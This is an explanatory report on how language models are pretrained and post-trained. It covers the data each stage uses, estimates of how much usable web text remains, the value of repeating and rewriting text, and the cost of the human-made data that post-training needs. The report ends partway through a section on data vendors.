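# Why post-training data has become a bottleneck for language models, and what can replace human-written examples

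## The stages of training and the data each one uses

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it in stages. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict existing text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world but does not reliably answer questions or carry out tasks. Later training, collectively called post-training, shapes how the model answers and acts. It uses example answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, and tasks whose results can be checked.

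People or models have to create most of that material. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 150 studies, reports that the quality and construction of post-training data often affect a model more than the choice of training algorithm does.

An invented request makes the stages easier to follow. An office worker has an unsorted sheet with product names in column A and prices in column B. The worker typed `=VLOOKUP(D2,A2:B50,2)` to look up the price of the product named in cell D2, then copied the formula down the column. Some of the copied cells show wrong prices and others show errors. The formula lacks a fourth argument, so VLOOKUP accepts an approximate match and assumes the list is sorted. It also lacks dollar signs, so the range moves down a row with each copy and excludes products at the top of the list. The corrected formula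 is `=VLOOKUP(D2,$A$2:$B$50,2,FALSE)`.

### Pretraining and mid-training

Pretraining data might include a page from a spreadsheet forum where somebody posted this complaint years ago and a stranger replied. Software splits the page into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss there is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually follows, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. Training on a reply that reads "add FALSE at the end" makes FALSE slightly more probable in similar places. The model learns from the page only through these next-token predictions. Nothing marks the reply as correct, and the stranger didn't write it to train a model.

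The best public account of such data comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which released its Olmo 3 models along with all their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76% came from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code. The web portion began as 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, language and repetition left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion.

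A base model has seen plenty of spreadsheet advice, but it may well continue the worker's complaint with "Same problem here, did you ever solve it?", because forum pages often go that way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The paper describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

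Many developers now put a shorter stage in between, usually called mid-training. The objective stays the same, but the text changes to a small, carefully chosen mixture, heavy in mathematics, code and questions with answers. The forum thread might reappear here as a multiple-choice question that asks which of four changes would fix a lookup that returns wrong prices from an unsorted list. A model would probably have written that question. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues had a small OpenAI model turn Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9 billion of the 100 billion mid-training tokens. Roughly 57 billion of the 100 billion are labeled "synthetic", which mostly means that a model wrote or rewrote them.

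The smaller Olmo 3 model's average score on mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8 over mid-training, which added less than 2% to the tokens it had seen. Some of that gain came from practice on similar problems, since the team generated part of the new data by imitating the training problems of a benchmark included in the average. The boundary between pretraining and mid-training also depends partly on what developers call each stage. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports training a much larger model on 20 trillion tokens, the first 15 trillion mixed for diversity and the last 5 trillion for quality, and counts all of it as pretraining.

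### Supervised fine-tuning

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Each example pairs a prompt with a complete good answer, such as a worker's complaint about a faulty formula followed by the corrected formula and a sentence on each fault. The model is still trained to predict the next token, now in the answer, so it learns to respond to such a complaint with a fix rather than another complaint.

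For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, to write these answers for about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also wrote the first batch of prompts, because users of the original GPT-3, the base model, seldom gave it plain instructions. Most of the later prompts came from users of an early version of InstructGPT that could follow instructions.

The Olmo 3 team used about 2.25 million SFT examples for its larger reasoning model, and other models wrote nearly all of the answers, including the long reasoning that precedes them. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher) is called distillation. The examples are somewhat less varied than one might expect from the total, because a third of them, about 753,000, come from a mathematics collection in which a single problem can appear sixteen times with different answers. People still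 contribute, mainly through the prompts, about 76,000 of which come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

In instruction tuning, model-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones, according to Manning's *Synthetic Data*, the publisher's summary of a chapter from a textbook on post-training. The summary lists two exceptions: work at the edge of what models can do, and establishing which answers are true. NVIDIA's recipe fits that description fairly well. Most of the SFT data for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* came from other companies' open models, and a model also simulated the user in the chat data. NVIDIA used data vendors for particularly hard research questions, which take 50 to 100 web searches, and then had models carry out the searches.

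### Preferences and reinforcement learning

Suppose the model can produce several decent replies to the office worker. One only adds FALSE, which fixes the wrong prices but leaves the errors further down the column. Another fixes both problems. A preference item contains the request, the two replies and a record that the second is better. It doesn't contain an ideal answer, and it doesn't need to include a reason for the choice, so it is useful where people can recognise good work more easily than they can produce it.

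For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields between six and 36 pairs, so the comparisons far outnumbered the prompts. OpenAI used them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score *r*. Training minimises the loss −log σ(*r*(better) − *r*(worse)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the better reply scores well above the worse one. Many developers now skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation.

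For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues assembled 200,000 pairs of replies without asking anyone to compare them. Each pair had one reply from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one from a Qwen model about a fiftieth of that size, and the larger model's reply was always labelled as better. Some labels must be wrong, since small models sometimes give the better reply. Pairing the larger model's replies with weaker ones still helped, even though training Olmo 3 to imitate the larger model's replies through further SFT had made it worse.

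In reinforcement learning (RL), an item consists of a task and a verifier, a program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. It may not include a reply. For the lookup problem, the item could be the worker's file, the request, and a short script that inserts the proposed formula, copies it down the column and compares the results with the right prices. Somebody still has to supply those prices and write the script. The model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

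InstructGPT's RL stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels, because a reward model scored the answers. Olmo 3 used 104,869 prompts covering mathematics, code, precisely worded instructions and general chat. Depending on the subject, software compared each answer with a reference or ran tests on it, or another model graded it.

Describing a piece of training data now takes more than a prompt and a reply. Li and colleagues propose treating each item as a bundle of the task, the model's behaviour, the feedback on that behaviour, and a record of where it all came from. Feedback can apply to the final answer, a single step of reasoning, the effect of one action, or the whole episode. The same broken spreadsheet could therefore supply four different items, which would teach different things and cost different amounts to prepare.

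### The counts side by side

Few developers publish figures for every stage. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives them for a model trained on AMD hardware, and notes that most models with downloadable weights have training data that is undisclosed or only partly documented. The table compares its counts with those for InstructGPT and the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, whose pretraining stopped slightly short of the full 5.9 trillion tokens.

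| Stage | InstructGPT (2022) | Olmo 3 (2025) | Instella-MoE (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | hundreds of billions of tokens | 5.5 trillion tokens | 7.1 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | none | 100 billion tokens | about 100 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations | about 2.25 million examples | about 2.9 million examples |
| Preferences | about 33,000 prompts with rankings | 200,000 pairs | 150,000 pairs |
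| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 prompts | 104,869 prompts | 29,800 prompts |

The rows use different units, which makes the stages hard to compare. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports them all in tokens. The smaller Olmo 3 model, which was trained on the whole mix, used 5.93 trillion in pretraining, 150 billion in the middle stages and 45 billion in post-training, so post-training was less than 1% of the total. For SmolLM3, another open model, the figures are 8 trillion, 3.2 trillion and 37.5 billion.

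A small amount of post-training data can do more for a model's usefulness than making the model a hundred times larger. Human judges preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained on a few tens of thousands of prompts, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without this training.

SFT sets grew by a factor of about 170 between InstructGPT and Olmo 3, but this does not necessarily mean that data is plentiful. The growth is almost entirely in model-written answers. The models that wrote them, chiefly from Qwen and DeepSeek, were trained on data that their makers have not fully disclosed, so the table leaves out any human work that went into those models. The two recent columns also overlap, because Instella-MoE took most of its SFT examples, and all of its preference pairs and RL prompts, from the Olmo 3 release. These counts are for developers who can borrow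 from stronger models and from each other. A company whose model is already the strongest has nobody to borrow from, and such companies do not publish their counts.

### What a data bottleneck is

In this report, data is a bottleneck if more computing power and better training methods would improve a model little without more or better data. Expensive data is not necessarily a bottleneck, and neither is scarce data if the model can keep learning from what there is.

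In Olmo 3, the RL stage was limited by computing power and the SFT stage by data. After the first release, Ettinger and colleagues ran RL for another 21 days on the same prompts. The model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and results had not levelled off when the team stopped for lack of computing power. In SFT, training on more reasoning from the available teacher made the model worse, and more computing power would not have changed that.

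"Not enough data" can also mean several things. A research group distinguishes three of them in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026):

- **Quantity** is a shortage of more of the same, such as further Wikipedia articles, or coding tasks no harder than the ones a developer already has.
- **Quality** is a shortage of better demonstrations of skills the data already covers. Expert step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems are an example.
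- **Coverage** is a shortage of data on skills the collection does not show at all. A developer may have thousands of finished financial models in Excel and no record of anyone building one.

The lookup formula probably has none of these problems, since many people explain VLOOKUP on the web. But finished workbooks do not record the work around the formula, such as noticing that two price lists disagree, asking a colleague which is current, and rebuilding the sheet. Even a million more forum threads would not supply that record. Li and colleagues warn against judging a collection's coverage by its size, because coverage depends on the sources, the filters and the teacher that wrote the answers.

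The case that post-training data has become a bottleneck runs in three steps.

1. Pretraining has already used much of the human-written text that is available.
2. The later stages need data of another kind: demonstrations, comparisons, and tasks with a means of checking them.
3. That data has to be made, and making it costs money, skilled time or computing power.

Forethought judges that limits on the quantity and quality of text are already somewhat reducing the gains from scaling up pretraining. The claim that later stages need a different kind of data has looked secure since OpenAI's contractors had to invent their own prompts. The dispute is mostly over what that data costs. *A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a dilemma in which careful human annotation grows rapidly more expensive, while simply adding more data brings diminishing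 returns. That is a serious problem if people have to produce the data, but if models can produce most of it, developers would mainly be paying for computing power, and the argument for a bottleneck in human-made data gets much weaker.

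## How much human text is left for pretraining

The largest published pretraining sets now hold about 33 trillion tokens. The public web probably holds around 100 trillion tokens of distinct text good enough to train on, though that figure could be several times too high or too low. So the developers who publish their numbers have used a large part of the good text, but probably not most of it. They can also get more out of the text they have by training on it several times or having a model rewrite it.

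### Epoch AI's estimate

Nobody has counted the words on the web. The standard estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, where Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), worked it out from five numbers:

1. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with a 95% range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.
2. The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text. This figure comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages on which most open training sets draw.
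3. Four bytes of text make about one token.
4. Between 10% and 40% of web text is good enough to train on.
5. Training on the same text several times makes it worth two to five times as much.

The page count, page length and token size give 250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4, or about 440 trillion tokens of raw text. Epoch's median is higher, at 510 trillion, because it comes from simulations over the full ranges, and the range for pages extends much further up than down. Keeping a fifth of that leaves about 100 trillion tokens, and multiplying by three for repetition gives the published figure of about 300 trillion. The 90% range for that figure is 100 to 1,000 trillion, according to Epoch's summary of *Will we run out of data?* (2024).

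About two thirds of the 300 trillion is therefore the same text counted again. The number is closer to a quantity of useful training than a quantity of writing, though people often quote it as the latter.

There is little evidence for what share of text is worth keeping. One team filtered out about 30% of its web data and got better results than with hand-picked collections. Another got its best results by discarding half of a collection that it had already filtered heavily. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no accepted measure of quality, and they call text better if training on it gives a better model. For Olmo 3, a later model, filters kept 15% of the documents, which is within Epoch's range, but removing duplicates then cut the remainder by three quarters. Common Crawl has captured many pages more than once, so some of that cut would not apply to an estimate based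 on unique pages. Even so, the estimate of 100 trillion distinct tokens may be somewhat high.

Epoch's earlier forecast was much gloomier. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, with central dates in 2024. They assumed that high-quality text was about half web pages and half curated sources such as books and scientific papers, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers later showed that carefully filtered web text could match or beat curated sources, which raised the estimate fivefold. Work on training with the same text more than once raised it by another two to five times. The forecast changed because researchers learned to use text they had previously dismissed, and that could happen again.

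### When one training run would use it all

Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If the largest training sets grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, they will reach 300 trillion tokens in 3.3 years (ln(300/15) ÷ ln(2.5)), some time in 2027. The table shows how long it takes under other assumptions.

| Usable stock | Years from 2024 if training sets grow 2.5 times a year | Years from 2024 if they grow 1.5 times a year |
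|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 4.6 | 10.4 |

The date when human text runs out depends more on how fast training datasets grow than on the size of the stock. At the faster growth rate, a tenfold error in the estimated stock moves that date by only two and a half years. Growth in the stock itself has little effect, since Epoch puts it at between 0% and 10% a year.

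Villalobos and colleagues used a slightly more careful method, averaging two projections of demand. One extended the historical growth rate of 2.4 times a year from about 10 trillion tokens, and the other was based on the computing power that developers are likely to have. Their central estimate for when demand will reach the available stock of human text is 2028, with an 80% chance that the date falls between 2026 and 2032.

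Those dates assume compute-optimal training. With a fixed computing budget, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more, and the loss is lowest at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Setting *N* to *D*/20 gives *D* = √(20*C*/6) for a budget of *C* operations. For the 5 × 10²⁸ operations that Epoch expected in 2028, *D* is about 400 trillion tokens.

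Most developers train a smaller model on far more text than the optimum, because a smaller model is cheaper to run every time somebody uses it. In exchange, they accept a slightly worse model for the same training budget. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on about 210 tokens per parameter, roughly ten times the optimum, and the 8-billion-parameter version on nearly a hundred times the optimum. With computing power held fixed, overtraining by a factor of *k* multiplies the text needed by √*k*. Five-fold overtraining therefore takes 2.2 times as much text and brings Epoch's date forward a year, to 2027. Hundred-fold overtraining takes ten times as much and brings it forward to 2025.

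The 2025 date has passed, and no published training set is close to 300 trillion tokens. Developers train small models on extreme amounts of text for their size, but they have not overtrained their largest models to the same degree. The ratio of training tokens to parameters has also become harder to interpret, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for any one token. Its training text comes to about 21 tokens per parameter, or about 670 per active parameter.

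Models could keep improving after a training run had used all the available human text. Loss is roughly *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β, where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, *E* is a floor, and *A*, *B*, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. If *D* can't grow, a developer can still reduce *A*/*N*^α by making the model bigger. Epoch estimates that this can provide gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before they level off, but the resulting models would be expensive to run.

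### How much has been used

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the world has reached "peak data", and Elon Musk has claimed that AI has exhausted all human data for training. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes both statements. OpenMined has an interest in the answer because it builds software for learning from private data, but it is clearly right about the raw numbers.

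*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports training sets of 32 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 33 trillion for the larger. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, also from 2026, used 20 trillion. Thirty-three trillion tokens is about 6% of the raw text in Epoch's estimate of the indexed web, and about a third of the distinct text worth keeping. That third becomes about a sixth if 40% of the raw text is worth keeping, and about two thirds if only 10% is. The true fraction is probably lower, because a training set can include code, repeated passes and text written by models. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* points out that DeepSeek names no datasets or licences, although the company does describe filtering out auto-generated web pages.

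Published training sets have also grown more slowly than the 2.5 times a year Epoch expected. At that rate, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would have become 94 trillion by 2026. The actual increase, from 15 to 33 trillion in two years, is about 1.5 times a year, and at that pace the stock would last into the early 2030s. But two models from different companies are weak evidence of a trend, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their numbers. Growth might have slowed because good text is already hard to find, or because developers get more from using their computing power on later stages. We can't tell which from the totals alone.

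The claim that human text is exhausted is fair when applied to Common Crawl, the free web archive. The Olmo 3 team started from about as many pages as Common Crawl has ever collected and rejected 96% of them. Any developer can do the same. The archive holds no large undiscovered supply of good English prose, and what remains in it is text that somebody's filter has already removed. But Common Crawl is only part of the web. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) quotes the archive's main crawl engineer, who calls the idea that it contains the whole web "absolutely not true". Epoch estimates that Common Crawl holds 130 trillion tokens, about a quarter of the indexed web.

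Developers can't freely use all of the remaining text. Websites can ask crawlers to stay away or block them, and some publishers now sell licences. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. If such limits removed half of the stock, developers would run out nine months sooner if training datasets grew 2.5-fold a year, and 20 months sooner if they grew 1.5-fold a year. The loss of quality could matter more, because the sites with the most to protect often publish edited text.

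Private text is more plentiful than public text, but developers can't use much of it. Epoch estimates that social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, and that using this text would delay the point when models have trained on all available text by only a year and a half. Training on people's messages would seriously violate their privacy. The text is also worse on average than web pages, and competing companies control it.

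Paying people to write more doesn't work at this scale either. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Models write far more cheaply, and OpenAI's alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. As some of that output ends up on websites, the web's growth becomes a less reliable measure of growth in human text.

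### Training on the same text again

The cheapest way to stretch a fixed collection is to go through it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues published the standard formula for what this is worth in 2023:

D' = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

*U* is the number of distinct tokens, and *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass. *D'* is the amount of new text that would have trained the model equally well. The constant *R\**, about 15 in their experiments, sets how quickly repeats lose value. After *R* repeats, another repeated token is worth e^(−R/R*) times as much as a new one, which is 82% after three repeats and 37% after fifteen.

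Four passes means three repeats, so *D'* is *U* × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−0.2))), or about 3.7*U*. A developer with 100 trillion tokens could train on them four times and do nearly as well as with 370 trillion fresh ones. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes the 2023 results as showing almost no loss up to four passes, worthwhile gains up to about 16, and no gains beyond 40.

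Newer experiments give a lower value for *R\**. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained 500 models on between 520 million and 2.6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 passes, and estimated *R\** at 4.4 for ordinary models. The table compares what the two values imply.

| Passes over the text | Worth in fresh datasets, R* = 15 | Worth in fresh datasets, R* = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
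| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 5.4 |
| No limit | 16 | 5.4 |

The lower value does little to undermine Epoch's estimate, because Villalobos and colleagues had already capped the benefit of repetition at a factor of five, reasoning that nobody trains for dozens of passes in practice. But it does rule out getting ten or fifteen times the use from the same text by repetition alone. Wu and colleagues also found that the shortfall from repeating text is greater in larger models, which is a disadvantage for the companies with the most computing power. Setting half of a model's parameters to zero, and changing which half during training, raised *R\** to 6.9.

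A more basic problem is that *D'* in the formula can only rise as data is repeated. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes training 300-million-parameter models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. Their loss on unseen text fell at first and then rose, because the models had begun to memorise the training text. Muennighoff and colleagues knew about this effect and left out most such runs when they fitted the formula. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) argues that any useful law has to account for the harm repetition can do.

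The harm from repeating text depends partly on how developers train. In the older experiments, researchers mostly kept the training recipe fixed and varied the number of passes. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) instead studies the lowest loss that any recipe can reach on a given collection of text with unlimited computing power. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports large improvements from fairly ordinary changes, such as cutting the text into different sequences on each pass, choosing the batch size carefully, and adding weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. The best settings can require so many sequential training steps that the run would take impractically long, however many chips the developer has.

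These results suggest that developers can get more out of repeating data than they did with the 2023 recipe. It is unclear how much more they can get at full scale, because the *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* experiments stop at 1.5 billion parameters and 3 billion distinct tokens, about a ten-thousandth of DeepSeek-V4's training set.

### Having a model rewrite real pages

A developer can also show the model the same information in different words, a method called rephrasing. A small language model rewrites a web page, and the developer adds the new version to the training set alongside the original. The small model might turn the spreadsheet forum's thread about VLOOKUP into a short tutorial, or into questions with answers. The facts are supposed to come from the page, whereas a model asked to write a textbook from scratch has to supply them itself.

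Rewriting could help simply by removing clutter, but it also changes the form of the text. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, had a model classify 10,000 web documents and found that under 2.7% were conversational, even though most people use language models by talking to them.

DatologyAI's *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025) presents BeyondWeb, a collection of web pages rewritten in many formats and styles. The team trained models on 60% ordinary web text and 40% rewritten text, then averaged their scores on 14 benchmarks. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 180 billion tokens, scored 63.7% with BeyondWeb, 61.1% with NVIDIA's best rewritten collection and 56.6% with web text alone. With BeyondWeb, the model needed 23.2 billion tokens to match what web text achieved with 180 billion, which DatologyAI advertises as a 7.7-fold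 speed-up. Part of that gain came from better source pages, because DatologyAI rewrote a high-quality selection of pages and compared the result with a lightly filtered selection.

A smaller experiment bears more directly on scarcity. The team gave models with 1 billion parameters a budget of 20 billion tokens and varied where the tokens came from:

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 20 billion distinct web tokens | 46.2% |
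| 10 billion web tokens, seen twice | 45.5% |
| 10 billion web tokens plus a model's continuations of them | 46.2% |
| A mix of web text and BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

Halving the distinct text lowered the score by less than a point, as the repetition formula would predict. Continuations made up the difference, and BeyondWeb did much better than the full 20 billion tokens of real text. DatologyAI concludes that good synthetic data can get past the limit set by natural text, but the experiment doesn't quite establish that. The model that wrote the synthetic text had learned from far more than 20 billion tokens, so it could add knowledge that the small collection lacked. DatologyAI raises this problem for the continuations, and it applies to BeyondWeb too. A company with no more text to train on can't count on that help unless its rewriting model has knowledge that the company's training set lacks.

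### How much of the mix to rewrite

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of mixing synthetic and real text, with over a thousand models of up to 3 billion parameters trained on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote web pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers, and wrote textbook chapters from scratch. The researchers trained models on each kind of text alone and mixed with real web pages, then measured their loss on unseen human-written text.

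Kang and colleagues found that training on rewritten text alone was no better than training on ordinary web text. A mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone five to ten times faster at larger data budgets. The best share of rewritten text settled at about 30%, and larger models benefited less from a high share of synthetic text. Synthetic textbooks did badly alone, and a mixture that was two thirds textbook was worse than one with no synthetic text. Kang and colleagues connect the textbook results with model collapse, the loss of variety when models learn from model output. Their baseline was unfiltered web text, so a developer with good filters should probably expect a smaller speed-up.

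Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, got its best results with a very different share of rewritten text, between 60% and 80%. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Scores rose at every share from 10% to 90%.

The two studies disagree at least partly because they measured different things. Kang and colleagues tested how well models predict human prose, and training on tables and tutorials is poor preparation for that. Niklaus and colleagues tested how well models answer questions. One of their formats, a table followed by a question and its answer, raised the score on a reading test called SQuAD by 18.7 points. SQuAD is one of twelve equally weighted benchmarks, so this gain alone added about 1.6 points to the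 average, which was only 13.8 for the best ordinary web collection. The same format lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, from 9.3 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data that looks like the test. A developer who wants both abilities would probably choose an intermediate share of rewritten text, and in both studies mixing in real text beat using rewritten text alone.

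According to the studies, the rewriting model can be small. DatologyAI saw little gain above 3 billion parameters, Kang and colleagues saw none above 8 billion, and Niklaus and colleagues usually saw none above 1 billion. Rewriting therefore takes little compute. FinePhrase, which Hugging Face built from its results, contains 486 billion tokens and took about 14,700 chip-hours, or roughly six days on 100 high-end chips. An earlier collection of 400 billion tokens, written by a model with 70 billion parameters, took about 352,000 chip-hours. Models trained on a mix of real text and FinePhrase's tables scored 17.2, compared with 13.8 for models trained on the best web collection.

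Variety in the generated text mattered more than following the requested format. When asked to turn pages into mathematics problems with solutions, a Qwen model followed the format every time, while Hugging Face's SmolLM2 gave a complete solution in only 68% of cases. Models still learned more from SmolLM2's output, which was more varied. In a sample of 10,000 texts, 7,619 of Qwen's began with the same word, while SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings.

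Rewriting text that quality filters reject could enlarge the stock. Niklaus and colleagues took the pages with the lowest quality scores and rewrote them as tutorials. Training on high-quality pages alone gave a score of 11.8, and replacing half of those pages with the rewritten ones raised it to 13.0. Epoch's estimate excludes 60% to 90% of web text, so if this works at scale, the usable stock is considerably larger than 100 trillion tokens. The experiment used only about 10 billion rewritten tokens, and nobody yet knows whether the gain would hold with a thousand times as many.

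### Rewriting when text is really scarce

In most rephrasing studies, the researchers could have used more real text. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, tested a shortage directly. In their main experiments, they gave models a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text. They reasoned that the next hundredfold increase in computing power will require ten times as much text as developers have.

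Their method, SynPro, uses reinforcement learning to train two small rewriting models. One rephrases pages, and the other reformats them as questions, comparisons or explanations. SynPro rewards text that is clear, faithful to its source, and contains what the model in training hasn't yet learned. Yu and Xiong needed only three rounds, retraining the rewriters on that model's current weaknesses and producing another batch whenever it stopped improving.

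| Model size | Distinct tokens available | Repetition only | SynPro | Fresh text throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.8 billion | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% |
| 1.1 billion parameters | 2.2 billion | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% |

The scores are averages over nine benchmarks. For the two larger models, rewriting a small collection over and over worked slightly better than an unlimited supply of new pages. Reinforcement learning raised the share of reformatted texts with a relevant question and a correct answer from 35% to 96%. Removing the reward for faithfulness eliminated about half of the improvement over repetition.

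These results support Yu and Xiong's view that developers have underused their text rather than exhausted it, but the benefit shrinks with scale. By their measure, SynPro made each distinct token worth about 43 fresh ones in the smallest model, 26 in the middle one and 18 in the largest. The benefit of simple repetition also fell, from about 8 to 5.5. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger, and no one knows where the decline stops. SynPro also trailed fresh text at every size on HellaSwag, a benchmark where FinePhrase's formats were weak too. Its gains didn't come from the limited text alone, since the rewriters started from a model trained on far more text, and a set of instruction-style tasks guided the choice of what to write.

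Rewriting existing text can ease shortages of quantity and, to some extent, quality. It does much less to improve coverage, especially when the rewrites are faithful to their sources, because a model can't turn a thread about VLOOKUP into a record of office work that nobody wrote down.

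## What the later stages need and what it costs to make

Post-training data would be scarce even if the web were endless, because the web contains plenty of finished work but little record of how people did it, and it can't contain judgements about a model that nobody has trained yet. Developers therefore pay people to make this data. They now spend roughly $7 billion to $10 billion a year with outside vendors. This is probably well under half of what they spend on computing power for training.

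### What the web leaves out

Software engineers have left the fullest public record of their work. The code-sharing site GitHub holds an enormous number of programs, and Stack Overflow holds questions and answers about code. Running a program also shows whether it works. *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), points out that most professions have no equivalent of GitHub. It gives the example of a petroleum engineer, who decides what to do next by combining measurements from a well, old files and specialist software. Textbooks on accounting, finance and medicine are easy to find online, but they don't reproduce the complicated situations that professionals face or the series of decisions they make.

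Companies also keep most of their practices private. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, divides the missing knowledge into how people do a task and how a particular company does it, given its systems, policies and standards. In the spreadsheet example, any experienced clerk would check which of the two price lists is current, but only people at the company would know that the sales team quotes from the regional list even when head office has issued a newer one. Foody runs Mercor, which hires professionals to make training data, and so benefits if the gap looks large.

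The blogger willdepue argues in *A Stargate for Data* that models would be as good at accounting and legal advice as they are at software if developers had equally good data for those fields. That may be right, but people have documented software thoroughly and computers can also check the results, so progress in software doesn't show how much the documentation alone helped.

Some post-training data couldn't be on the web because it concerns a particular model. When OpenAI's contractors ranked replies for InstructGPT, they compared text that OpenAI's models had just written. Developers also want tasks that their current model fails, which they can identify only by trying the model.

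A web ten times larger with the same mix of pages would help a little, because it would have more of the rare pages where someone explains a piece of work from start to finish. But it still wouldn't include companies' private email or people's rankings of the new model's replies.

OpenAI had to hire people to write prompts and answers for InstructGPT even though, by Epoch's estimate, its base model had been trained on less than 1% of the good text on the web.

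### What running out of text adds

So post-training data is scarce mostly for reasons other than text running out. But running out of text makes the existing shortage matter more, in two ways.

Pretraining brings less improvement than it used to, so developers look for more in the later stages. According to 虎嗅网, the leading teams now use about as much computing power for post-training as for pretraining. They don't necessarily need equal amounts of data for both, because reinforcement learning can use a lot of computing power on a modest number of tasks.

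Developers also have fewer untouched sources to search for post-training material. The first models trained to reason with RL practised on mathematics and coding problems that people had already put online with answers or tests. Those problems were free too, but willdepue says that developers are quickly running out of hard ones. Developers can also turn ordinary web pages into prompts, but they get less from pages they have already used. As models improve, the supply of useful tasks can shrink even while the number of tasks on the web grows, because a model learns little from a problem it always solves.

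### From crowd workers to professionals

According to 虎嗅网's survey of the data industry, *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), outsourced data work for a long time mostly meant labelling pictures and short pieces of text. Chatbots required different work, so companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI hired thousands of people to write what a helpful assistant would say and to rate the chatbots' replies.

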